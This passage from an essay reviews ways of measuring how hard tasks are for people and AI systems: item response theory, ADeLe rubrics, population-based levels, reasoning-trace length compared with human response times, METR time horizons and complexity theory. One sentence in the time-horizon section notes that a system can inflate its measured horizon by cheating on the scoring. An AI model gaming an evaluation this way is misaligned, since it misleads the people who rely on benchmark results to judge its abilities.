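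Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004) that item response models do test the hypothesis. In the strictest of these models, the Rasch model, every item has the same *a*, so items can't switch order of difficulty as the sum and the puzzle do. Researchers do reject the model when answers don't fit it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that this tests the hypothesis only together with others, such as the assumption that all the items draw on one ability, but scientists in every field test hypotheses this way.

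Michell answered that the information about gaps comes from an assumption about chance. If ability alone determined the answers, everyone above an item's difficulty would get it right, everyone below it would get it wrong, and the results would give only an order. The model turns that order into distances by assuming a particular shape for the random part of people's answers. This seems a serious difficulty, because a researcher could stretch the top half of the ability scale, bend the curve to match, and predict exactly the same answers. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a model can fail, so it's unfair to say that psychologists test nothing. But a good fit mainly supports the ranking of people and items, and doesn't establish that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of ability.

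### Rating what each question demands

Estimating item difficulties also requires answers from enough people or machines. Some AI researchers have estimated difficulties from the answers of many AI models rather than people, but the meaning of such a scale changes whenever better models arrive. The study of 591 language models described earlier has the same limitation, because its factors depend on which models it included.

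*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates the questions themselves. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 written rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs.

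A language model reads each question and its scoring rule and assigns a level from 0 to 5 or above on every rubric, without data on how any system answered. For 17 × 24, it might assign a modest level for quantitative reasoning and almost nothing for scientific knowledge. If someone hid the multiplication in a ten-page story, the levels for attention and volume should rise while the level for quantitative reasoning stayed the same. A plain success rate would fall in the same way whether the multiplication got harder or the story got longer. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often include demands their designers didn't intend.

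Researchers also use the ratings to profile each AI system. For each kind of demand, they plot how often the system succeeds at each level. The curve should fall as the level rises, and the system's ability is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Ability and difficulty therefore share a scale, much as θ and *b* do in item response theory. However, an item's difficulty comes from a rubric rather than from anyone's answers, so researchers can profile one system without comparing it with others.

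Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a separate program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted more accurately than programs that used only the text of the question, especially on kinds of task it had not seen before. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares it with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model trained further to make the same predictions. On unfamiliar tasks, the program with the ratings was better at separating the questions a model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Its stated probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates.

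This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that affects machine performance, but weaker evidence that they measure hardness for people. For instance, a rubric could predict machine errors well by tracking question length, even if people hardly noticed the extra length. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand the list.

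### Tying the levels to the world's population

The ADeLe levels were supposed to have a rough human meaning. At each step up, about a tenth as many people in the world should succeed. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check this and to correct the levels where it fails. They define the level of an item as

*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

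where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base, or the factor by which the share falls at each level. With a base of 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and an item that 1% can solve is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate *p*. In one PISA question, students work out how fast a man called Bernard walks, using the length of his steps (0.80 metres) and a formula linking step length to steps per minute. The answer is about 5.4 kilometres per hour, and only 19% of the 15-year-olds in the PISA sample got it right. The researchers gave a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and asked what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly. The model was supposed to consider schooling, ageing, health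 and forgetting. If it answered 8%, the question would move from level 0.7 to level 1.1.

The questions came from five sources: PISA, the school tests in TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark that 189 British and American residents had taken. All the questions could be answered from text alone.

To validate the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the men or the pupils of one country, and had them estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. They then compared the estimates with the actual rates. On ICAR, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the model, and the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On PISA the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.83, and on TIMSS between 0.53 and 0.71.

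Before any adjustment, the subgroup's rates on ICAR already correlated at about 0.95 with those of the full sample, although their average error was larger than after adjustment, at 7 points. So the language models mainly corrected the overall level. On TIMSS, the unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, higher than the rates adjusted by any of the five models. The comparison is rough because Romero and colleagues averaged the unadjusted correlations over groups, but it suggests that the adjustments on TIMSS made the ranking of questions less accurate overall.

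The test was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was used to predict the results of a full sample that included it, and everyone in that sample had taken the same assessment. Estimating the world's success rate means extrapolating from 15-year-old pupils, or from middle-aged British volunteers, to everyone alive. The five models produced considerably different estimates. Romero and colleagues report average errors on the UK Biobank questions of 18 percentage points for one model and 41 for another. These are presumably differences from the original sample's results, since nobody knows the true world figures. They show how much the estimates depend on the choice of model, but not which model is right.

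Romero and colleagues sorted countries by how well the method worked on TIMSS and found one group with a correlation of about 0.59 and another with about 0.02. The first included the United States, England and Australia, and the second included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. A correlation of 0.02 is a severe problem for a method meant to represent the whole world. The researchers conclude that accuracy declines predictably with cultural distance from the language models' training material. That is plausible, but sorting countries by accuracy is bound to produce a more accurate group and a less accurate one. Showing that the decline is predictable would require measuring cultural distance first and then checking whether it predicts the errors in new countries.

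### How far the levels can be trusted

Romero and colleagues used their estimates to calculate what the base should be for each kind of demand. The results were often far from the original assumption of 10. The base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and expression, and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Two steps up the volume scale would therefore cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000, while two steps up the spatial scale would cut it by a factor of about 1.6. A system at level 3 on both scales would compare very differently with people on each, so it is a mistake to compare uncorrected levels across abilities.

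The corrected bases are uncertain too. Each comes from a straight line through the average estimates at no more than five levels, and few of the available questions were at the hardest levels. For social cognition, the line sloped the wrong way because questions with higher ratings were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

Guessing may also distort the results, since the formula for *L* doesn't correct for it. If a quarter of people can get a four-option question right by luck, its level can hardly exceed 0.6 with a base of 10, however difficult it is. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions were multiple choice. A sample of 189 people is also too small to distinguish a level 5 item, which only one person in 100,000 can solve with a base of 10, from an item that nobody can solve.

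Romero and colleagues describe the levels as a ratio scale, which would make "twice as hard" meaningful. Their definition has a natural zero, where everyone succeeds, but they also use an earlier version of the formula that puts every level half a step higher when the base is 10. Items that 10% and 1% of people solve are at levels 1 and 2 under their definition, but at 1.5 and 2.5 under the earlier formula, so the second item is twice as hard only under their definition. Even then, "twice" describes the logarithm of the share of people who solve the item. A separate argument would be needed to connect that to how demanding the item is for any one person, as it would for seconds or pupil width.

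### Which humans to compare with

Romero and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the samples that AI researchers use. Many claims of human-level performance rely on graduate students, colleagues or online workers who happened to be available. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples, different questions for people and machines, and no reporting of uncertainty.

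A worldwide baseline would be less arbitrary, but it includes babies and people with dementia, so, as Romero and colleagues point out, it may be easier for a machine to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. It also gives most weight to the largest countries. By contrast, the DeepMind proposal's representative adults have all finished upper secondary school. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a worldwide average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A machine with an ability of 1.5 would outperform about 93% of people, but it would only be average among graduates whose mean ability is 1.5.

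Romero and colleagues reply that the world's population only fixes the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale, and that anyone can then place graduates, children or machines on it. But the choice of population still matters, even for a scale meant to cover everyone, because changing the population can change the order of the items as well as the zero and the unit. For most people in France, translating *bonjour* is easier than multiplying 17 by 24, and in Singapore it may well be the other way round. The TIMSS figures from Romero and colleagues also show a correlation of 0.83 between one country and the full sample, which means that the questions people find hard are largely, but not completely, the same across countries.

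### When people disagree with the answer key

Counting failures also assumes that the answer key is right. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* by giving benchmark questions to people. In the first version of the study, they took 30 questions from each of ten benchmarks, most of them about social situations, humour or morality. The 240 participants, recruited online, rated the possible answers on sliders from 1 to 100 instead of choosing one.

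On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer to a question. For about 27% of the 300 questions, fewer than half agreed with it. One benchmark labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants found it supportive. More than half of all ratings fell between 20 and 80, although nearly all the official answers corresponded to an end of the scale.

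A later version covers nine benchmarks, with 117 participants and 2,685 answers. Average agreement with the answer key across benchmarks was 69.7%, ranging from 88% for simple ethical questions to 45% for judging whether a message was supportive. The supportiveness task had three possible answers, so random guessing would match the key about a third of the time, and 45% is above chance, though not by much. Ying and colleagues describe it as below chance because they compare it with 50%.

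The later version also asked participants how confident they were. Confident participants clustered at both ends of the scale on some questions about irony, such as "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." The two groups had understood the question differently rather than struggled with it, and whichever group disagreed with the answer key would count as having failed.

A high failure rate can come from a demanding question, an ambiguous one or a wrong answer key. Item response theory can catch some wrong keys. If people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get one item "wrong", its discrimination parameter, *a*, will be negative, so the answer should be checked. The theory is little help when equally able people sincerely disagree about the answer. A system trained on the official labels could score 100% on the test of supportive messages and appear far above human level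 without understanding support any better than the participants did.

The objection is weaker when one answer is demonstrably correct. We can verify that 17 × 24 is 408 without a survey, and Ying and colleagues exclude research-level mathematics and similar benchmarks from their argument. For subjective questions, they recommend comparing a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers.

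### How much the answers vary

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 published papers and ran 50 AI models on them. A typical question might be how much someone is to blame for an accident. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers checked how well its average answers matched the human averages.

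The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in human averages on text experiments. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, one half's averages accounted for 93% of the variation in the other's, after a correction for the smaller groups. Errors in converting the experiments probably don't explain the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 experiments, their averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original human averages, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62%.

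The models' answers also varied less than the human participants' answers. Across repeated runs, the variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. So a model can come fairly close to the average human answer and still give almost the same answer every time.

One person who answered the same question ten times would probably vary less than ten different people would, so the models' low variation doesn't necessarily make them unlike an individual person. The low variation is a problem mainly if researchers substitute repeated runs of one model for a group of people, because they would then underestimate how often people disagree or fail.

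When Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the distribution of human answers directly, the typical mismatch on text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. Romero and colleagues rely on a similar ability when they ask language models how many people could solve a question. But Wu and colleagues could check the model's estimates against participants' answers, and no such answers exist for the world's population.

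## Hardness as time and computation

If everyone in a group can work out both 7 × 4 and 17 × 24, the failure rate doesn't show which problem is harder, but the time people take does. Time also has a true zero and a standard unit, so it seems the best candidate for a real measure of hardness. But it measures how hard someone's thinking is only if the person spends that time thinking and keeps going until the problem is solved.

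### What the stopwatch includes

One of the cleanest results about thinking time comes from Saul Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). People memorised a list of one to six digits, saw another digit, and indicated as fast as they could whether it had been on the list. Their average times fell close to a straight line:

time in milliseconds = 397 + 38 × (number of digits on the list)

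Sternberg proposed that people compare the new digit with each remembered digit in turn, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds cover seeing the digit, choosing a response and moving a hand.

A list of six digits requires twice as many comparisons as a list of three, but the total time rises only from 511 to 625 milliseconds, or 22%. This is because the total includes 397 milliseconds that would pass even without any comparisons. Subtracting them leaves a time that doubles as expected, but that correction relies on Sternberg's theory that the comparisons happen one after another. The psychologist James Townsend later showed that comparisons running side by side, and slowing each other down, can produce the same straight line. In that case, the 38 milliseconds added by each digit wouldn't be the duration of a single comparison.

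Response times on harder tasks also depend on how careful people choose to be. Ana might answer 17 × 24 in ten seconds and be right 80% of the time, or check her work, take twenty seconds and be right 95% of the time. Checking doubles her response time, but the problem is no harder. Response times are therefore difficult to interpret without error rates, and psychologists usually report both.

### Comparing seconds with tokens

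A recent study compares human response times with the amount of text that AI systems produce while they work. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the problems that take people longest also produce the longest traces.

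They counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the computer than on the problem, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences explained when the paper came out. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and there were seven kinds of problem, counting arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words separately. The human data cover very different numbers of people and problems:

| Task | What people did | Problems | Human data |
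|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | Worked out sums | 168 | 60 people |
| Syllogisms | Solved problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 people |
| Argument evaluation | Judged whether statements were consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning | Inferred one relation from others | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judged causes in short stories | 144 | 58 people |
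| ARC puzzles | Inferred how coloured grids change and applied the rule to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between human time and model trace length within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven tasks. Human times and model traces were both shortest for arithmetic and longest for the ARC puzzles.

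The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from seven averages, for tasks so different that almost any sensible measure of work would put arithmetic at one end and ARC at the other. The 0.57 correlation is more informative because it comes from comparing problems of the same kind, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish a common scale of hardness. Researchers usually correlate the logarithms of human time and trace length. If trace length were always proportional to the square root of human time, the logarithms would correlate perfectly. But a problem that took people four times as long would produce a trace only twice as long, so how much harder it was would depend on whether hardness was measured in seconds or tokens.

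### The dispute over reasoning traces

Critics published several letters in response, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. The dispute is mostly about whether the length of a trace reflects how much work a model needs to do.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that if the length of a model's reasoning trace reflects the computation a problem requires, changing that length should change how well the model performs. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks under five settings, one of which removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. They also found that, on 12 addition problems, people were slower with two-digit numbers than with one-digit numbers, while the model wrote about as many tokens for both.

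De Varda and colleagues replied that traces do grow with complexity, but that traces for very easy sums are already near their minimum length and have little room to shrink. Hu and Wang tested this reply with two gpt-oss models. They compared additions with subtractions, sums with and without carrying, sums of two and of three numbers, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. The harder version produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were written in digits but not in words, and the larger model's traces followed the same pattern.

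These results mostly concern the direction of the effect, whereas Vankov and colleagues objected to its size. A model whose traces grew by 2% where people's times grew by 50% would pass Hu and Wang's test but still look wrong to them. The stronger part of their objection concerns the setting with no trace. If the model can solve most of the problems without writing anything down, the tokens don't measure work it had to do, though they might still measure work it tends to do, which is also what response times measure in people.

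Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more about harder problems because their training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations. Hu and Wang cite evidence that copying long demonstrations isn't the whole explanation. If it were, small models trained to imitate the traces of larger reasoning models should correlate with human times about as well as the larger models do. Instead, the correlation falls from an average of 0.64 in the larger models to 0.34 in their imitators. The larger models had learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, which seems to contribute something that copying doesn't.

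A letter by Y. Hu raised a different concern. Writing the trace could help a model reach an answer even if the words don't describe the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be a transparent record, since people's descriptions of their own thinking aren't either. That is a reasonable defence of counting tokens rather than reading them, but the count is also doubtful if many of the tokens don't affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues on mathematics questions, in which between 30% and 60% of a model's reasoning steps had very little effect on its answer. Such padding wouldn't undermine the count if it were always the same proportion of the trace, but nobody has established that it is.

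There are also direct counterexamples. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The second task includes the first, so it can't require less work by any ordinary definition. A correlation of 0.57 is compatible with many such cases.

Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. In Dujmović's analogy, a bird and a car both take longer to travel further, but they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues answered that their claim is about how much time or computation a sensible problem-solver would devote to each problem, not which algorithm it would use. In saying so, they concede most of Dujmović's objection. The remaining correlation between human time and model computation could arise because people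 and models must do some of the same work to solve the same problems.

Vankov and colleagues add that the correlation couldn't settle the old argument about whether human-like thinking needs a system that manipulates symbols, because researchers disagree about whether reasoning models already manipulate symbols internally.

### How much of the time is reading

People take longer over a long question partly because they have to read it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured how much this matters. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some observations. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose between two explanations: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. The official answer is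 that his phone rang.

Arthur recruited 127 people online and kept 120 after removing those with implausible times. Each person answered 40 of the 160 questions, so about 30 people answered each one. Question length correlated at 0.669 with the time people took, so length alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in time.

Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which compare human times with trace lengths after controlling for question length. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven reasoning models, with gpt-oss-120b the highest. All of these were statistically reliable, so reading time doesn't explain the whole relationship. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model and was only told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which Arthur couldn't reliably distinguish from R1's. The training of reasoning models may therefore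 matter less here than the original paper suggested. Hu and Wang report correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 without controlling for length, so some of their figures may partly reflect reading time.

Arthur also ran the same model many times with some randomness and averaged the traces. The partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.32 for another. This is what we'd expect if a single trace is a noisy measurement, like a single response time from one person.

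Arthur chose abductive reasoning because it offers fewer shortcuts. A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one, but a story about Alec has no logical form that marks the question as difficult. The models also got many of the same questions wrong as people did, which Arthur takes as evidence that they were reasoning and not remembering the answers. For the worst questions, it is at least as plausible that some are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, like the disputed items that Ying and colleagues found in other benchmarks. Where at least three quarters of the models failed, only 48.7% of people agreed with the official answer, and guessing between the two options would have scored 50%.

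### Changing the budget, and giving up

Some models have a setting for how much effort to use. Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on this setting by running the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles. The average match was almost identical at all three levels, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 each time. They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort between problems, and that the setting only caps that effort.

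This conclusion is too strong for the experiment. In arithmetic, traces were about equally long at low and high effort, and on other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang acknowledge that finding the same correlation at every effort level is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the trace. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. It used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The values were between 0.41 and 0.43, which slightly favored no effect, but Hu and Wang would have needed a value below a third to call the evidence moderate.

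Time has a more serious problem as a measure of hardness when people are free to stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. Human time and trace length were still somewhat correlated across puzzles, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

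Many people evidently gave up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The extra time on successful attempts was also largest for the hardest puzzles. So the average time on a very hard puzzle mixes long attempts by people who persisted with short attempts by people who didn't. If enough people quit early, a harder puzzle could have a shorter average time.

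Wang found a similar pattern for intuitive reasoning, though it was less clear in people. On relational reasoning, people's successful attempts again took longer, but the result for the models changed direction depending on how Wang fitted the data, and each model made only five to eight errors. The data also don't identify the participants, so we can't tell whether a given person takes longer when they succeed or whether the people who succeed are more patient.

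One remedy is to average only the successful attempts, but this has its own bias. The people who solve the hardest problems are unusually able or stubborn, so the average times for hard and easy problems would describe different groups of people.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures difficulty in human time and accepts this bias. Its best-known statistic is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Length means the time a skilled person takes, not the time the system runs, so a system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

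Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds to several hours. People with relevant skills attempted them, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They used the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very slow people. Where they had no successful attempt to time, they estimated the length. Then they ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

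P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

- P is the probability that the system completes a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes people.
- *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and P is one half.
- *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the system succeeds about 77% of the time. It succeeds about 23% of the time on a four-hour task, which is two doublings above the horizon.

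This is the same formula as in item response theory, with log₂ *h* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from measured time rather than from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so it has a unit that doesn't change when better models arrive. It is meaningful to say that one system's horizon is twice another's, but that doesn't mean the first system is twice as capable.

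How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A horizon of one hour for people new to a project might therefore be only a few minutes for people who know it well.

In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is the newest measurement that METR treats as usable. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it didn't regard the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. To tell whether a newer system's horizon is 20 hours or 200, METR would need many longer tasks and people willing to spend days on each. A system can also raise its measured horizon by cheating on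 the scoring.

### What the shape of the curve reveals

Half the time is a low standard for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons depends on how success declines as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), considers the simplest possibility, that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of getting through then halves with each further stretch of length *h*, as a radioactive substance decays:

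P = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives ln 0.8 = (*t*/*h*) × ln 0.5, so

*t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = −0.223 / −0.693 ≈ 0.32

A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a ratio of 0.32. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, a paper about abilities that current AI tests tend to miss, reports ratios of about 0.2 for recent models and 0.04 for humans. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about two hours for the models and 24 minutes for humans.

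A low ratio means less reliable performance on short tasks, but it also means that success falls off more slowly on long ones. On METR's curve, the model's ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6, and the humans' ratio of 0.04 to about 0.3. On a 100-hour task, ten times the 50% horizon, the model would succeed about 12% of the time and the humans about 27%. With a constant failure rate, the success rate would be 0.1%.

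People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes during long tasks, but the ratio isn't good evidence for this, because combining results from different people also flattens the curve. Suppose everyone has a constant failure rate, but half the people have a 50% horizon of one hour and the other half have one of 100 hours. Each person's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon is 0.32. The group as a whole has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 43 minutes, so its ratio is 0.15, even though nobody in it recovers from mistakes any better than a constant failure rate implies. Differences among tasks of the same length could flatten a model's curve for the same reason. A fair comparison would need repeated attempts by the same people at many tasks of each length, which would be very expensive.

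### When human time is the wrong measure

The time a task takes a person might also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers about as easily as 7 × 4, although the longer multiplication would take Ana many minutes. The calculator's time horizon would be enormous on multiplication and zero on everything else.

The opposite case is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at perception and movement, so we do these things without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it. If this is right, the time a task takes us partly reflects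 how well evolution prepared us for it, not just how much computation it needs.

The objection is decisive against human time as a universal measure of difficulty, but weaker against METR's use of it, because the relationship between human time and model success can be checked. Across the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, human time predicted the models' average success rates very well, accounting for about 83% of the variation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software and reasoning. The models have improved a great deal since then, but a gap of that size means that "a one-hour task" doesn't describe a single level of difficulty for a machine, so a time horizon needs to be reported with the kind of task it was measured on.

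### Counting steps instead of seconds

Computer scientists count the steps a method needs and ask how fast that count grows with the size of the problem, so that the measure doesn't depend on any particular person or machine. The usual school method of multiplication needs 4 products of single digits for two 2-digit numbers, 16 for two 4-digit numbers and 64 for two 8-digit numbers, so the count grows as the square of the length. Growth like this is polynomial, and computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time.

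Other problems seem to be much harder. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 trips, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. Some methods are faster than checking every trip, but nobody has found one that always finds the shortest trip in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

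The time people take on the traveling salesperson problem does not follow this classification. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) gave people maps with between 10 and 120 points and asked them to draw a short tour. The time they took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, so a map with 120 points took about twelve times as long as one with 10. If human effort followed the classification, it would have taken trillions of times as long.

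These results are consistent with the mathematics, because people solved an easier problem. They drew good tours without guaranteeing that they were the shortest. They could also see the layout, and tended to follow its outline rather than compare all the alternatives. A complexity class describes a problem under a particular standard of success, and people often choose a different standard. It also describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, usually in the worst case. A single question such as 17 × 24 has no complexity class, because it has only one size.

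Measures of individual problems get closer to what people find hard. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) studied the travelling salesperson problem, a logic puzzle and the knapsack problem, in which people decide whether some selection of objects can reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. If the limit is very generous, almost any selection works, and if it is very strict, obviously none does. The problem is hardest in between, where a solution only just exists or only just fails to. Franco and colleagues calculated such properties from the problems alone and found that they predicted both how long people took and how often they were right.

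This is probably the strongest evidence that hardness is a property of the task. The same calculation applies to three unrelated puzzles, and it explains why one knapsack problem is harder than another of the same size. But it works only for problems with a precise mathematical form. No comparable calculation exists for how hard it is to work out whether Alec's phone rang, or for most of what people do when they think.

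### A proof about a different kind of hardness

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have used complexity theory to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like cognition in any practical amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations somewhat more often than random choice would. The standard is deliberately low, because a task that is intractable for her should be at least as hard for a real company that wants near-perfect imitation.

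The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for her task.
2. Take a known problem in which someone supplies examples from a source and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a problem of this kind is NP-hard, in a version of the definition that allows random choices.
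3. Give the examples to Dr Ingenia's method as if they were human behaviour, and test the program it produces on new examples. If the program beats chance, the source was predictable. If it doesn't, the source wasn't.
4. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Assuming that this is impossible, Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy disputes the third step, pointing out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Hirahara's result allows the source to be almost anything, including one constructed to be as hard to learn as possible. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, and it might fail completely on those other sources. If it did, the third step would not follow, and there would be no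 contradiction.

The travelling salesperson problem is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie along one straight road, the solution is to drive to the end and back. A proof about all possible maps therefore doesn't establish how hard a particular kind of map is. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues would also rule out things machines can already do. With labelled photographs of cats and dogs in place of human behaviour, it would prove that no machine can efficiently learn to tell the two apart, although machines have done this for years.

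Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that the mathematics could use whatever regularities human behaviour has. Real learning systems also have inductive biases, meaning that they find some patterns much more easily than others, so the proof would have to show that human behaviour remains hard to learn for systems with the biases that engineers actually use. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases either. But they claim to have a proof, and without an argument that human behaviour is among the hard cases, they have proved only that some sources are intractable to learn.

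Even a repaired theorem would only be about how much computation it takes to find a program that behaves like a person. That is separate from how much it takes to run the program or to have a particular thought, so the theorem wouldn't measure how hard thinking is. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can multiply 17 by 24, but Ana needs only a few seconds to do it.

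## Hardness as effort and brain activity

Failure rates and response times depend on what people do with a problem, so both are misleading when someone misreads the question or quits early. Measuring brain activity might avoid this. It could apply to any task, including the story about Alec's phone, and might detect effort in someone who never gives an answer. This would only work if some part of the brain became more active whenever thinking got harder, whatever the thinking was about.

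### One network for many hard tasks

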